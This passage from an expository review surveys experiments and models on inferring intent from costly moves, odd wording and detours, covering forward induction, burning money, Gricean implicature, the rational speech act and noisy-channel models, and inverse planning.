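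The students don't seem to have reasoned this far. If they had, entrants and second players would always have matched on the equal split, but they did so in only 38% of entries. Experiments in which people simply divide money suggest that perhaps 20% of first players would enter for the sake of fairness, but only about 5% did. Balkenborg and Nagel point out that the argument takes four steps and that people in other experiments rarely manage more than two.

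They also offer a much simpler account, in which each player assumes the other chooses at random. A first player who assumes this expects 4.5 on average from bidding for the 9 and 3 from the equal split, so she takes the 7. A second player who assumes the entrant chose at random expects 1.5 from the unequal split and 3 from the equal one, so he picks the equal one. This account fits the Bonn data well. It fits the battle-of-the-sexes experiments less well, because it predicts that first players stay out there too, but those who entered tended to get their favourite outcome.

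Balkenborg and Nagel suspect that the result depends on the presence of a fair alternative. They compare it with experiments in which one person proposes a division of money and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. People often reject an 8–2 split when the proposer could have offered 5–5, but less often when the only other allowed offer was 2–8. People judge a choice partly by what the chooser passed over, which is the basic idea of forward induction, but in the Bonn game this may have worked against the entrant. Someone who bids for 9 when 6 each was available looks greedy, and a second player may understand the bid and still refuse it.

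### Burning money

A player can also make a costly first move by publicly destroying some of her own payoff before the game starts. Eric van Damme in 1989, and Elchanan Ben-Porath and Eddie Dekel in 1992, studied what an observer should conclude from this. In the coordination game from the last section, without the outside option, Player 1 gets 3 if both play A, 1 if both play B and nothing otherwise. In this version, she can destroy 1 unit of her payoff before they play.

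1. If she burns 1 and plays B, she ends up with 0 at most. Without burning anything, she can guarantee herself 3/4 on average by playing A one time in four and B three times in four.
2. So if she burned the money on purpose, she is playing A. Player 2 does best to play A too, and she ends up with 3 − 1 = 2.
3. Now suppose she doesn't burn anything. If she knew that burning would get her 2, she can't be planning to play B, which would get her 1 at most.
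4. So she is playing A in this case as well. Player 2 plays A, and she gets the full 3.

In theory, then, she gets her favourite outcome without burning the money, just because both players know that she could have. This conclusion is odd, and it requires much more of Player 2 than the first two steps do. He has to work out how he would have interpreted her burning the money, and then assume that she worked this out too.

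Early experiments gave little support even to the first two steps. Krol and Krol (2019) describe a 2013 study by Beck and colleagues of a market for expert services. In that study, the option to burn money did not raise players' earnings, whether or not they used it. Beck and colleagues weren't surprised that the unused option had no effect, given how much reasoning such an effect requires, but they were puzzled that burning money didn't raise earnings either.

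In Huck and Müller (2005), *Burning money and (pseudo) first-mover advantages*, first players burned money only about 6% of the time. They had an advantage only when people saw the game as a sequence of moves rather than as a table. Huck and Müller also ran a version in which the first player chose between two identical games. That choice can't reveal anything about her plans, yet it gave her a similar advantage. The advantage therefore looks more like the focal point that Cooper and colleagues described than like an inference from a sacrifice.

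### Burning on purpose and by accident

Krol and Krol designed an experiment to separate the effect of an intentional sacrifice from the effect of moving first. They recruited 96 students in Wrocław and replaced the table of payoffs with pictures. Two players each choose a large set of figures, with four circles and three squares, or a small set, with four circles and one square. If they choose different sets, each gets everything in their own set. If they choose the same set, the circle player gets the circles and the square player gets the squares. Each figure was worth about six US cents.

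Each set also contained black circles, which were worth nothing to the circle player. Before the main game, she chose between two versions that were identical except that one had one black circle in each set and the other had two. Choosing the version with two burned one figure. With one black circle in each set, she was sure of at least 3. With two, she could get 5 if she took the large set and the square player took the small one, and at most 3 otherwise, so burning made sense only if she was going for the large set.

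In the main treatment, the circle player chose the version herself. In the control treatment, she pressed one of two keys without knowing which version each led to, because the experimenters had assigned the keys by coin toss. The square player knew this. The two treatments had the same sequence of moves and the same payoffs, and differed only in whether the loss was deliberate. Version numbers in a software project can differ in the same way, when a developer typed one and a tool filled in another by default.

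Circle players burned a figure in 37.5% of plays in the main treatment. After deliberate burning, they were more likely to take the large set, and square players were less likely to. In Krol and Krol's statistical model, which predicts each choice from the conditions of play, deliberate burning shifts the circle player's tendency to take the large set by +1.17 and the square player's by −0.60. In the control treatment, where the burning was accidental, the shifts are only about +0.02 and −0.09. Square players therefore treated a deliberate sacrifice, but not a random one, as evidence of a plan, rather than just reacting to the loss or the order of moves. They were right about what circle players went on to do.

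The circle player's favourite outcome, in which she takes the large set and the square player takes the small one, occurred in 12% of plays when she chose not to burn and 38% when she did. Burning seems to have worked well as a signal, but the gain did not quite make up for the one figure burned. Without burning, circle players got their favourite outcome 12% of the time, their second-best outcome 50% of the time, and otherwise a clash. Leaving black circles aside, these are worth 7, 5 and 4 figures, for an average of 4.85. After burning, the average would have been 5.76 even if every other play had ended in the second-best outcome, so the gain was at most 0.91 of a figure. This comparison is rough, because the people who burned may have differed from those who didn't.

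Krol and Krol also tracked the eye movements of one student in each session. The version the circle player had not picked stayed on the screen, and the square player had to look at it to tell whether the circle player had burned anything. Tracked square players looked at it in 62.5% of plays when the choice was deliberate and in 14.1% when it was random. Circle players, who already knew what was in the version they had not picked, looked back at it about as often as square players looked at it when the choice was random.

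Square players who looked also responded more strongly. When they had looked, the circle player got her favourite outcome 4% of the time without burning and 69% of the time with it. These percentages work out at only 1 play in 27 and 9 in 13, from eight people in the main treatment who each played the square role eight times under the eye-tracker. With so few plays, the exact size of the effect is less convincing than the difference in where people looked.

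Krol and Krol think burning worked here, unlike in earlier experiments, because of the pictures and the training, since students had played 16 simpler rounds before the option to burn appeared. They also made the circle player's guaranteed payoff easy to see, so that giving up a figure looked much like giving up an outside option. The circle player usually did badly in the training rounds, which may have given her more reason to try burning. The experiment changed all of these things at once, so it can't show which mattered most.

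### An unused chance to burn

Krol and Krol's data also fit the theory's claim that a player gains from having a chance to burn money even when she does not use it. When no money was burned, square players took the large set less often in the main treatment, where the circle player had chosen not to burn, than in the control, where a coin had decided. The circle player's worst equilibrium, in which the square player has the large set and she has the small one, occurred in 50% of these plays in the main treatment and 61% in the control.

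But this outcome had occurred only 41% of the time in the training rounds, when burning wasn't possible. Having the option to burn and not using it may have left the circle player worse off than not having it. Krol and Krol suggest that if burning shows that she is going for the large set, people may take not burning to show that she isn't. This inference is simpler than the one in the theory and leads to the opposite conclusion. However, the training rounds came earlier in the session, so experience may also explain part of the difference.

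An unused signal may work better when the players want the same thing. *Pre-Play Communication with Forgone Costly Messages* (Blume, Kriss and Weber, 2016) studied the stag hunt, a game in which both players do best if both take a risk, but either can play safe and be sure of a smaller payoff. Groups usually coordinate on the better outcome when everyone must send a free message first. The experimenters made messages optional and charged a small fee for sending one. People sent far fewer messages, yet they could reach the better outcome about as often as with free messages.

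Forward induction can explain this. A player who feared that the other would play safe could have paid a little to send a message, so one who stayed silent probably already expected things to go well. This inference is easier to accept than the one in the burning-money game because nobody loses by drawing it. By contrast, a square player who accepts the same kind of argument has to give up the large set.

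### Looking back or looking ahead

A person's response to a surprising move can also match forward induction even if they haven't thought about the move at all. In *Do players reason by forward induction in dynamic perfect information games?* (2016), Ghosh, Heifetz and Verbrugge had 50 students in Groningen play against a computer. The players took turns and could see all earlier moves. The computer moved first and often passed up a payoff that it should have taken under backward induction. The instructions explained that the computer always played the best response to some plan it attributed to the student, and that it didn't learn from earlier games. So the experiment gave the students one of forward induction's main assumptions, that the surprising move had a purpose.

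Two of the games differed only in the computer's payoffs:

```
Computer's payoff if ...                   Game 1    Game 2
it stops at its first turn                    3         2
it stops at its second turn                   2         3
it goes on and the student then errs          4         4
```

Suppose the computer doesn't stop at its first turn. In Game 1 it has given up 3, so stopping later for 2 would leave it worse off. It must be playing for the 4, so it will go on, and the student should too. In Game 2 it has given up only 2 and may stop later for 3, so the student should stop first.

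The experiment didn't clearly show that the students reasoned this way. Each played both games eight times, with the picture rearranged each time, and 42 of the 50 went on at least as often in Game 1 as in Game 2, which fits forward induction. But Ghosh and colleagues also included, as a control, a shortened Game 1 that began with the student's turn. The computer hadn't given anything up in this version, and under forward induction the student should stop. Only six students went on more often in the full game than in the shortened one, two of them by a wide margin, while 24 went on more often in the shortened one. A similar comparison for another pair of games gave no clear support for forward induction either.

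The students' comments suggest a different explanation. Many of them looked ahead to the computer's next decision and ignored its previous one. In Game 1, the computer would choose between a sure 2 and a gamble that might pay 4, and they expected it to gamble. In Game 2, the sure payoff was 3, and they expected it to take that. One student described averaging the gamble's possible payoffs and comparing the result with the sure amount. This reasoning leads to the same choice in the full and the shortened game, because it doesn't depend on what the computer has already given up. Only one student both played as forward induction predicts and gave an explanation consistent with it.

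Without the shortened games, the experiment would have looked like good evidence that people reason by forward induction. Any study that infers how people interpret a sacrifice only from what they do next could mislead in the same way.

Students in Wrocław looked back at what the other player had given up, while students in Groningen mostly did not. The Wrocław students faced people and the Groningen students faced a computer, which could matter. The games also differ in how much a player can work out by looking ahead. In a coordination game, the remaining payoffs support more than one equilibrium, so a player has good reason to look at past moves to judge which one to expect. In the Groningen games, a guess about the computer's attitude to risk was enough to choose a move. People may use forward induction mainly when easier methods don't give them an answer, though neither experiment tested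 this directly.

### Movers who doubt they will be understood

Asking people to explain their reasoning gives more direct evidence of it. Evdokimov and Rustichini (2016), in *Forward induction*, had people play an outside-option game and explain their thinking in detail. Many of the explanations showed that the player understood forward induction very well. These players were also more likely to play as it predicts than those who cited the advantage of moving first or some other reason. So at least some players make the inference, although writing out their reasoning may have led some of them to think harder than they otherwise would have.

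A small fraction of the participants understood forward induction but lacked confidence that others did. For a first player, this doubt can be a good reason to take the outside option. In the Bonn game, a bid for the 9 beats the sure 7 only if more than seven in nine second players accept it, and 18% did. First players' 128 bids earned them an average of about 2. A first player who stayed out may have understood the signal and correctly guessed that most second players wouldn't accept the bid.

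## An odd or broken sentence

A philosophy teacher writes a reference for a pupil who has applied for a philosophy job. The teacher praises the pupil's English and regular attendance at tutorials, and writes nothing else. The reader will conclude that the teacher thinks the pupil is no good at philosophy. Grice (1975) uses this example in *Logic and Conversation* to show how a reader can work out what a writer meant by an odd choice of words.

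The letter gives less information than Grice's maxims require. Grice lists four ways of failing to fulfil a maxim. A speaker can violate it quietly, which is likely to mislead the hearer. A speaker can opt out, for example by saying "my lips are sealed". Two maxims can clash, as when someone says that a friend lives "somewhere in the South of France" because naming a town would mean guessing. Or a speaker can flout a maxim, which means breaking it so blatantly that the hearer is bound to notice. The reader of the reference has to work out which of these has happened:

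1. The teacher isn't opting out. Someone who didn't want to cooperate would not have written at all.
2. He isn't short of information, because the candidate was his own pupil.
3. He hasn't misunderstood the task, because he knows that the reader wants to hear about the pupil's philosophy.
4. So he left it out on purpose, and there must be something he wants to get across but is reluctant to write down.
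5. That makes sense only if he thinks the pupil is bad at philosophy.

This is a way to tell a signal from a hidden reason or a mistake. A teacher who was unwilling to say more, or who knew nothing more, would have a hidden reason for writing so little, and one who didn't know what the letter was for would be making a mistake. The reader can treat the omission as a signal only after ruling these out. Grice doesn't mention simple carelessness, such as leaving a second page on the printer, but the letter closes with "Yours, etc.", so the teacher evidently meant to stop there.

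Each step relies on something the reader knows about the writer. If the teacher had met the pupil only twice, the same letter would show little more than that they barely knew each other. Grice also recognises that one remark can support different conclusions depending on whether the speaker planned it. Suppose someone answers a simple question by insisting that the answer is certain and listing all the evidence. A hearer who thinks the speaker is rambling may begin to doubt that the speaker is so sure, while a hearer who thinks the long answer is deliberate will take it to mean that the matter is controversial.

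Grice holds that a speaker implicates something only if they think the hearer can work it out, just as the sender in forward induction has to expect to be understood. But a hearer who recognizes that a remark is a signal may still not know what it means. When someone says that a friend with a new job at a bank "hasn't been to prison yet", the speaker may mean that the friend is easily tempted, or that his colleagues are treacherous. Grice accepts that the implicature is indeterminate when several explanations fit.

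### Putting numbers on the inference

Grice's theory doesn't specify how strong an implicature should be. Goodman and Frank (2016), in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, describe a model that does, called the rational speech act model. It has a literal listener, who takes words at face value, a speaker, who chooses words with that listener in mind, and a pragmatic listener, who reasons about the speaker. For an utterance u and a state of the world w:

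```
Literal listener:     L0(w | u)  ∝  P(w) if u is true in w, and 0 otherwise
Speaker:              S(u | w)   ∝  exp(alpha × log L0(w | u))
Pragmatic listener:   L(w | u)   ∝  P(w) × S(u | w)
```

The speaker is Boltzmann-rational, with alpha in place of beta. She values an utterance more when it leads the literal listener to assign more probability to the right answer.

Suppose a blue square, a blue circle and a green square are on a table. The speaker has one of them in mind, each is equally likely, and she can use one word. She says "blue".

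1. The literal listener thinks that the blue square and the blue circle are equally likely.
2. A speaker who means the blue square can say "blue" or "square". Each word leaves the literal listener with two candidates, so with alpha at 1 she says "blue" half the time.
3. A speaker who means the blue circle can say "blue" or "circle". "Circle" identifies it for certain, so it is twice as good, and she says "blue" only a third of the time.
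4. The pragmatic listener compares 1/2 with 1/3 and gives the blue square a probability of 0.6.

The last step works like the inference about the reference letter, since the listener considers what the speaker could have said but didn't. The result also depends on how careful the speaker is. With alpha at 5, a speaker who means the circle says "blue" only 3% of the time, and the probability that she means the square when she says "blue" rises to 94%. With alpha at 0.5, that probability is 55%.

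Goodman and Frank review several tests of the model. In the first, people saw sets of geometric shapes and divided $100 between the objects a speaker might mean. Their average bets closely matched the model's predictions, once the experimenters had separately measured which objects people expected a speaker to talk about. There is less evidence that people reason about a speaker who is herself reasoning about a pragmatic listener. In several experiments, people did no better than chance on problems that required this, though a later experiment found signs of deeper reasoning in about 15% of participants.

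These results are mostly about listeners. Goodman and Frank note that real speakers are often egocentric and prone to error, so a listener who follows the model may give them too much credit. The model also leaves out an important kind of error, because its speaker sometimes picks a vague word over a precise one but never uses a word that is false of what she means, however low alpha is. If a speaker says "blue" when she means the green square, a listener who follows the model can't detect the mistake.

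### Why use more words than necessary?

Saying that someone "caused the car to stop" suggests that they stopped it in an unusual way, perhaps by pulling the handbrake or driving into a hedge. The sentence would be true of ordinary braking too, but then the speaker would have said "stopped the car". In a similar example from Grice, a reviewer writes that a singer "produced a series of sounds" corresponding closely to the score of "Home sweet home". The reader asks why the reviewer didn't write "sang", and concludes that the performance was dreadful.

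This seems like a natural case for the rational speech act model, since the longer wording costs more effort and the listener can ask what the speaker gained by it. However, Bergen, Levy and Goodman (2015), in *Pragmatic Reasoning through Semantic Inference*, proved that the basic model can't produce the inference. Suppose a short and a long wording have the same literal meaning, and either could describe a frequent event or a rare one. The literal listener treats the two wordings alike, so they differ only in their cost to the speaker:

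```
S(long | w)
------------  =  exp(alpha × (cost of short − cost of long))
S(short | w)
```

The event w doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the speaker is equally likely to choose the long wording whichever event she has in mind. With alpha at 3 and costs of 1 and 2, she chooses it 4.7% of the time. A listener who hears it therefore learns nothing about the event. If he gave the frequent event a probability of 2/3 beforehand, he still does. Further rounds of reasoning don't help, because each starts from a listener who treats the wordings alike.

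Bergen and colleagues relate this to the problem of games with several equilibria. If everyone used the long wording for the rare event, nobody would gain by changing, but the same is true if everyone used it for the frequent event, or if nobody used it at all. People still settle on the first arrangement, which is the efficient one. When Bergen and colleagues had people play one-shot communication games with signals of different costs, players matched the most expensive signal with the least likely meaning.

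One proposed explanation is that the efficient arrangement is a focal point, but Bergen and colleagues object that this doesn't explain why it stands out. Another is that languages evolve towards efficiency, but that can't account for success on the first try. Their solution is to assume that the listener is unsure exactly what the speaker's words mean. She may use the long wording for only the rare event, only the frequent one, or both, and the same is true of the short wording. The listener averages over all these possibilities.

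This helps because a precise wording is more useful to a speaker who means the rare event. If the short wording covers both events, a literal listener will lean towards the frequent one, which helps a speaker who means that event. With the numbers above, if the long wording is reserved for the rare event and the short wording covers both, a speaker who means the rare event uses the long wording 57% of the time. If the long wording is reserved for the frequent event, a speaker who means that event uses it only 14% of the time. Long wordings are therefore evidence of rare events. The effect is small at first, raising the listener's probability of the rare event from 33% to 37%. Two more rounds of reasoning raise it to 50% and then 80%, but most people in the experiments that Goodman and Frank review did not reason that deeply.

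Schwarz (2023), in *Pragmatic non-equivalence despite semantic equivalence*, argues that the proof relies on unrealistic assumptions. One is that the listener knows exactly how much the speaker minds using extra words. In Schwarz's analysis, "pockets" and "a pocket" are both true of anything with at least one pocket. A speaker who says "a pocket" has shown that she doesn't mind a slightly longer phrase. If there had been several pockets, she would probably have said "several pockets", so there is probably only one. A speaker who says "pockets" may just like to be brief, so the listener can't conclude that there is only one.

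Schwarz offers this only as a proof of concept, but it adds to the theory of forward induction. The listener can draw the inference because the speaker's preferences are in doubt and her choice of words reveals something about them. In the outside-option game, by contrast, doubt about what Player 1 wants weakens the inference from her move.

### When a word goes missing

A sentence can also be odd because something went wrong with it. A noisy channel is a model in which the words received may differ from the words intended, whether because the writer slipped, the line was bad or the reader misread. The reader works back to the intended sentence with Bayes' rule:

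```
P(intended | received)  ∝  P(intended) × P(received | intended)
```

The sentence "The mother gave the candle the daughter" literally means that the candle received the daughter. Suppose that for every writer who means this, 1,000 intend to write "The mother gave the candle to the daughter", and that writers drop the word "to" one time in 500.

| What the writer intended | P(intended), relative | P(received \| intended) | Product |
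|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence as written | 1 | about 1 | 1 |
| The same sentence with "to" | 1,000 | 1/500 | 2 |

The odds are 2 to 1 that the writer dropped a word. "The mother gave the daughter to the candle" is equally absurd, but to correct it the reader has to suppose that the writer added "to". This error is less likely because a dropped word has to come from the sentence, while an added word could be any word in the language. If it happens one time in 2,000, the chance that the writer made it here is one in three. To correct "The ball kicked the girl", the reader has to suppose that the writer dropped both "was" and "by". If each is dropped one time in 500, independently, the chance that this happened here is about 0.4%.

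Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi (2013), in *Rational integration of noisy evidence and prior semantic expectations in sentence interpretation*, tested whether readers behave like this. They took five pairs of constructions and made implausible sentences by reversing the roles, as in the candle example. People read 80 sentences, of which 10 were implausible, and answered a question about each, such as whether the daughter received something. A "yes" showed that the reader had mentally corrected the sentence. In one variation, the experimenters put errors into half of the 60 filler sentences, which were there to hide the purpose of the test. In another, they raised the share of implausible sentences from 1 in 8 to 5 in 16. Gibson (2016), in *Language processing over a noisy channel*, gives the results for the implausible sentences:

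| | Literal readings |
|---|---|
| Correction needs two changes | 93.4% |
| Correction needs one change | 56.1% |
| … the writer would have added a word | 66.1% |
| … the writer would have dropped a word | 46.0% |
| One change, with errors in the fillers | 42.7% |
| One change, with more implausible sentences | 72.6% |

The two variations matter most for telling mistakes from deliberate choices, because they had opposite effects. Readers corrected more of the odd sentences after seeing slips elsewhere, but fewer after seeing more odd sentences. Poliak and colleagues, in *It's not What You Say but How You Say It*, take the second result to mean that readers who keep seeing implausible sentences become more willing to think they are intentional. The formula gives the same pattern. In the candle example, making dropped words twice as common raises the probability of an error from 67% to 80%.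 Making strange meanings two and a half times as common instead lowers it to 44%. So a user's earlier typing errors should make an assistant more inclined to read the next strange request as a mistake, while earlier strange but correct requests should make it less inclined to do so.

People can also judge how error-prone someone is from cues unrelated to the sentence. Gibson, Tan and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Underestimate the Benefits of Being Misunderstood*, found that native English speakers were more likely to correct implausible sentences when they heard them in a foreign accent. This helps when the speaker has made a mistake, but it also makes listeners more likely to replace an unusual meaning the speaker intended with an ordinary one.

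The original list of errors was too short. *Rational Sentence Interpretation in Mandarin Chinese* (Zhan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a later experiment with sentences like "The package fell from the floor to the table". Correcting this by adding and dropping single words takes four changes, so readers should almost always have taken it literally, but they often corrected it. They seem to treat swapping two phrases as a separate kind of error. Yet they rarely suppose that a writer swapped the nouns in "The ball kicked the girl", perhaps because a writer would notice having made a ball the subject of "kicked". Zhan and colleagues found a similar pattern in Mandarin. In all these cases, readers consider which errors a person could plausibly have made without noticing.

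Researchers still disagree about where the corrected readings come from. According to *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference* (2025), some think that people get the meaning wrong as they read, while others think that they first understand the sentence correctly and go wrong when they answer the question. People might also guess that an experimenter who shows them nonsense wants them to fix it. To address this, Poliak and colleagues used Russian sentences that all made sense but sometimes had an unusual word order. Readers often misread the unusual sentences as having the more common order, and did so more when fewer changes separated the two. The whole effect is therefore unlikely to come from reacting to nonsense.

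### Learning what kind of mistakes someone makes

A reader who has seen a writer make errors could expect more errors of every kind, or more of the same kind. Ryskin, Futrell and colleagues (2018), in *Comprehenders Model the Nature of Noise in the Environment*, tested which happens with 293 people online, then repeated the experiment with 880. Each person saw 95 sentences, described as transcripts of someone's speech that might contain errors. They had to retype each sentence, editing it if they thought the speaker had intended something different.

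Twenty of the sentences showed participants what kind of errors to expect. One group saw dropped words ("in the nick time"), another saw added words ("to in the nick of time") and a third saw swaps ("in the time of nick"). A fourth group saw a mixture of these errors, and a fifth saw no errors in these sentences. Everyone also got 15 test sentences, some of which allowed more than one correction. "The bat swung the player" might be a swap for "The player swung the bat", or it might have lost two words from "The bat was swung by the player".

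People's corrections matched the kinds of error they had seen. In the larger experiment, those who had seen dropped words put words back more often than the mixed group did, and those who had seen swaps were more likely to swap phrases. The planned analysis found no reliable effect of this kind for added words, but one that Ryskin and colleagues ran afterwards did. Readers therefore seem to learn how often a writer makes each kind of error, so a writer who often drops words gives them little reason to suspect swaps.

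Surprisingly, people who had seen added words also became more likely to infer dropped ones. Ryskin and colleagues speculate that these readers blamed a careless typist, who might make either error, whereas swaps suggested an inattentive speaker. If so, readers were guessing the cause of the errors and using it to predict new ones.

The task may also have made people quick to see mistakes. In the larger experiment, participants changed at least 93% of the test sentences, while readers in the 2013 study took literally more than half of the sentences that needed one change. The studies used different sentences, and Ryskin and colleagues had picked theirs because people tended to see errors in them, but they had also asked their readers to look for errors. An assistant with similar instructions might also correct too much.

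### Errors made on purpose

The rational speech act model explains signals but has no errors, and the noisy-channel model explains errors but treats the speaker as a black box with no strategy. Bergen and Goodman (2014), in *The strategic use of noise in pragmatic reasoning*, combine them. Their literal listener first works out which sentences the speaker might have intended, then takes those sentences at face value:

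```
L0(m | received)  ∝  P(m) × sum of P(u) × P(received | u)
                     over all intended sentences u that are true of m
```

Here m is the meaning. The speaker chooses her words knowing that noise may change them and that the listener will allow for this. A more sophisticated listener then reasons about that speaker.

Suppose someone asks "Who went to the movies?" and the answer is "Bob". To keep the example small, Bergen and Goodman assume that either Alice went, Bob went, or nobody did. They also assume that only full sentences are grammatical answers, which makes "Bob" a broken sentence.

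1. The literal listener knows that nobody would intend to say just "Bob", so he concludes that noise has removed some words.
2. The likeliest original is "Bob went to the movies", which needs only four deletions. "Alice went to the movies" would have to lose four words and have "Alice" turn into "Bob" as well.
3. The speaker foresees this. Saying "Bob" gets her meaning across with less effort, so she says it on purpose.
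4. A more sophisticated listener expects speakers to do this and no longer needs to suppose that anything went wrong.

This works however little noise there is, as long as there is some. If each word has a one in a hundred chance of getting lost, four particular words will all disappear about once in a hundred million sentences. But the listener has already heard "Bob" and only has to compare the possible explanations, and the others are even less likely. Speakers can therefore use fragments far more often than real noise would produce them. The fragment must keep the part of the sentence the listener needs, since "Went to the movies" wouldn't tell them whether Alice or Bob went.

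Grammar might instead contain a rule that allows a name as the answer to a "who" question. Bergen and Goodman think such a rule wouldn't cover enough cases. If one person says "I think I've discovered the culprit" and another replies "The butler!", the rule doesn't apply because nobody asked a question, but the reply is still clear.

Bergen and Goodman's second example is emphasis. "BOB went to the movies", with stress on the name, suggests that only Bob went. In their model, stress has no meaning of its own. Stressed words are louder and longer, so the listener is less likely to mishear them, but they take more effort to say. If the speaker knows that Bob went alone, a listener who mishears the name as "Alice" will believe something the speaker knows to be false. If the speaker knows that Bob went but isn't sure about Alice, the same mishearing is less bad, because Alice may have gone too.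 The first speaker has more reason to stress the name and is therefore more likely to do so, which lets the listener infer from the stress that Bob went alone.

The same reasoning explains where people put the stress. "John introduced MARY to Bill" suggests that John introduced only Mary to Bill, while "John introduced Mary to BILL" suggests that he introduced her only to Bill. "I PASSED the test" suggests that the speaker didn't do brilliantly, because a speaker who knows she only just passed has the most to lose if the listener hears "aced" instead.

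This work is purely theoretical, and Bergen and Goodman rely on their own intuitions about the examples. Their account of fragments is more convincing than their account of stress because it needs only a speaker who anticipates a literal listener. With stress, the two speakers' incentives differ only slightly at first, and the model needs further rounds of reasoning to turn this into a clear difference in meaning. Listeners may have learned what stress conveys, even if stress first came to convey it in the way they describe.

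The argument about emphasis also applies to the developer who writes "2.3.1, not the latest". The extra words make it harder for an assistant to mistake the number for a slip and correct it. Someone whose build would break under 2.3.4 has more reason to add them than someone who would be happy with either version, so they are evidence of a strong reason. But the developer may still be wrong about what 2.3.4 does, because people can be just as emphatic about a false belief as a true one.

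## A person who takes the long way round

People who are just going somewhere usually aren't trying to communicate, as speakers usually are, so an observer has to work out their reasons from their movements. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) gives the example of a woman who stops in the street, turns and runs back the way she came. She may be moving erratically towards her destination, she may have changed her mind, or she may have finished an errand that the observer didn't notice, such as posting a letter.

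Baker and colleagues turned these explanations into models of an observer. Each model contains a planner that tries to reach a goal in a maze by a short route, where a straight step costs 1 and a diagonal step costs √2. The planner is Boltzmann-rational, and the observer works backwards from the path to the goal with Bayes' rule. The models differ in the goals they allow:

- In the fixed-goal model, the planner has one destination, and any detour is noise.
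- In the changing-goal model, it may switch to another destination after any step.
- In the errand model, it may have a stop to make on the way.

Baker and colleagues compared these with the simple rule that the planner is heading for whatever it last moved towards, regardless of the rest of its path.

In the first experiment, 16 people watched a dot, described as an alien, move through mazes with three marked goals. At pauses in the animation, they rated how likely each goal was. Some mazes had a wall with a gap in it. When the dot went round the wall, people rated goal A nearly twice as likely as goal B, even while its latest steps fitted both equally well. The shortest route to B went through the gap, so a dot heading for B should have used it. As in forward induction, the observer learns from an option the mover passed up.

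In the second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer path and judged what the dot's goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched a dot travel to a goal, then predicted its route from a new starting point. The table shows how closely each model's answers correlated with people's average judgements, where 1 is a perfect match.

| | Fixed goal | Changing goal | Errand | Last move only |
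|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current goal | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Earlier goal | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Next route | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the last-move rule did almost as well as the best model, so the figures are less impressive than they look. The models differed clearly on only a few paths, mostly in the mazes with a gap. Only the errand model passed the harder test of predicting the next route. Baker and colleagues suggest that people choose whichever kind of explanation best fits everything they have seen the agent do.

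In the first experiment, the fixed-goal model matched people's judgements best with a beta of 0.5, and the errand model with a beta of 2.5. If only the extra distance counts, a walker with a beta of 0.5 is about 2.7 times as likely to step towards the goal as directly away from it, and a walker with a beta of 2.5 is about 148 times as likely. Because the fixed-goal model leaves out errands, it can only account for a detour by assuming that the walker is careless.

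### How long a detour, and how often

In the third experiment, people inferred an errand more readily when the detour was long and when the dot passed through the same spot from several starting points. They didn't infer one when a wall explained the change of direction or when the dot's routes had no turning point in common.

Suppose someone going straight home takes a wrong turn at one corner in ten, while someone with an errand turns off there nine times in ten. Each turn towards the shop then multiplies the odds of an errand by nine. If the odds start at 1 to 100, one turn raises them only to 9 to 100, but three turns raise them to about 7 to 1. Seeing the same detour on another day adds similar evidence.

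The evidence also depends on how the person normally moves. *Beyond rationality* reports that people quickly learn someone's habitual extra movements and discount them when inferring that person's goal. Whether they explained an extra movement by a goal depended on how efficient it was for that person, not on how far the path departed from the shortest one.

How much an observer can learn from someone's actions depends on the environment. The dot's path round the wall showed where it was going only if the wall had a gap. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) treats choosing an environment as a design problem, in which the experimenter looks for those that reveal the most about how someone thinks.

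However, as with the developer who types 2.3.1 three times, repetition doesn't rule out a false belief. Baker and colleagues assume that the walker knows the whole maze, so their models can't represent such a belief.

### Avoiding the doughnut shop

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) adds false beliefs and temptation. In its example, a neighbourhood has a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. The shortest route to the café passes one branch. Alice sets out along it and ends up eating doughnuts. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop, and eats at the café.

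The model of temptation is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses value with delay:

```
value now  =  utility / (1 + k × delay)
```

Someone who discounts like this may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. When the thirtieth day comes, they change their mind and take the $100.

Suppose k is 1, each step takes one unit of time and walking costs nothing. A doughnut is worth 10 on arrival and −9 one step later, when regret sets in. Lunch at the café is worth 4 on arrival and 4 one step later. The values are then:

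| | Seen from home | Seen one step from the doughnut shop |
|---|---|---|
| Doughnut | 0.70 (3 steps away) | 2.00 (1 step away) |
| Café by the short route | 1.24 (5 steps away) | 1.80 (3 steps away) |
| Café by the long route | 0.94 (7 steps away) | |

At home, the café by the short route looks best to both women. Alice is what Evans and colleagues call naive, meaning she expects to keep her present priorities. She takes the short route, and at the shop the doughnut looks better. Beth is sophisticated, meaning she correctly predicts what she will do later. She knows the short route will end in a doughnut, which is worth 0.70 to her now, so she takes the long route, which is worth 0.94.

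An observer who sees only the paths will infer different preferences depending on which explanations the model allows:

| The observer allows for | Beth's long route to the café | Alice's stop for doughnuts |
|---|---|---|
| Random error only | She likes the café and walks carelessly | She likes doughnuts and walks carelessly, since the other branch was nearer |
| Ignorance | She wanted noodles and didn't know the noodle shop was closed | She wanted doughnuts and didn't know the nearer branch was open |
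| Temptation | She prefers the café and is avoiding the doughnuts | She prefers the café and gave in |

If Beth didn't know that the noodle shop was closed, she chose her route because of a mistaken belief, and an assistant could have helped by telling her. If she was avoiding doughnuts, she had a hidden reason for the longer route, and an assistant that "corrected" it to the shorter one would have sent her straight to the doughnuts.

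However, self-control explains the detour only for a narrow range of payoffs. In the worked example, suppose the café's two payoffs are equal but the observer doesn't know how large they are. If each is below about 3, Beth would rather have the doughnut, and if each is above about 4.4, she can walk past the shop without giving in. A Bayesian observer gives less weight to an explanation that works only between such close values.

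People's judgements follow the same pattern. When people knew nothing about the walker's tastes or knowledge, their written explanations appealed to false beliefs and simple preferences more often than to temptation. Evans and colleagues also showed 120 people two earlier trips on which the walker had gone efficiently to the café, and told them that the walker knew the area. Their highest-rated explanation was avoiding temptation in Beth's case and giving in to it in Alice's.

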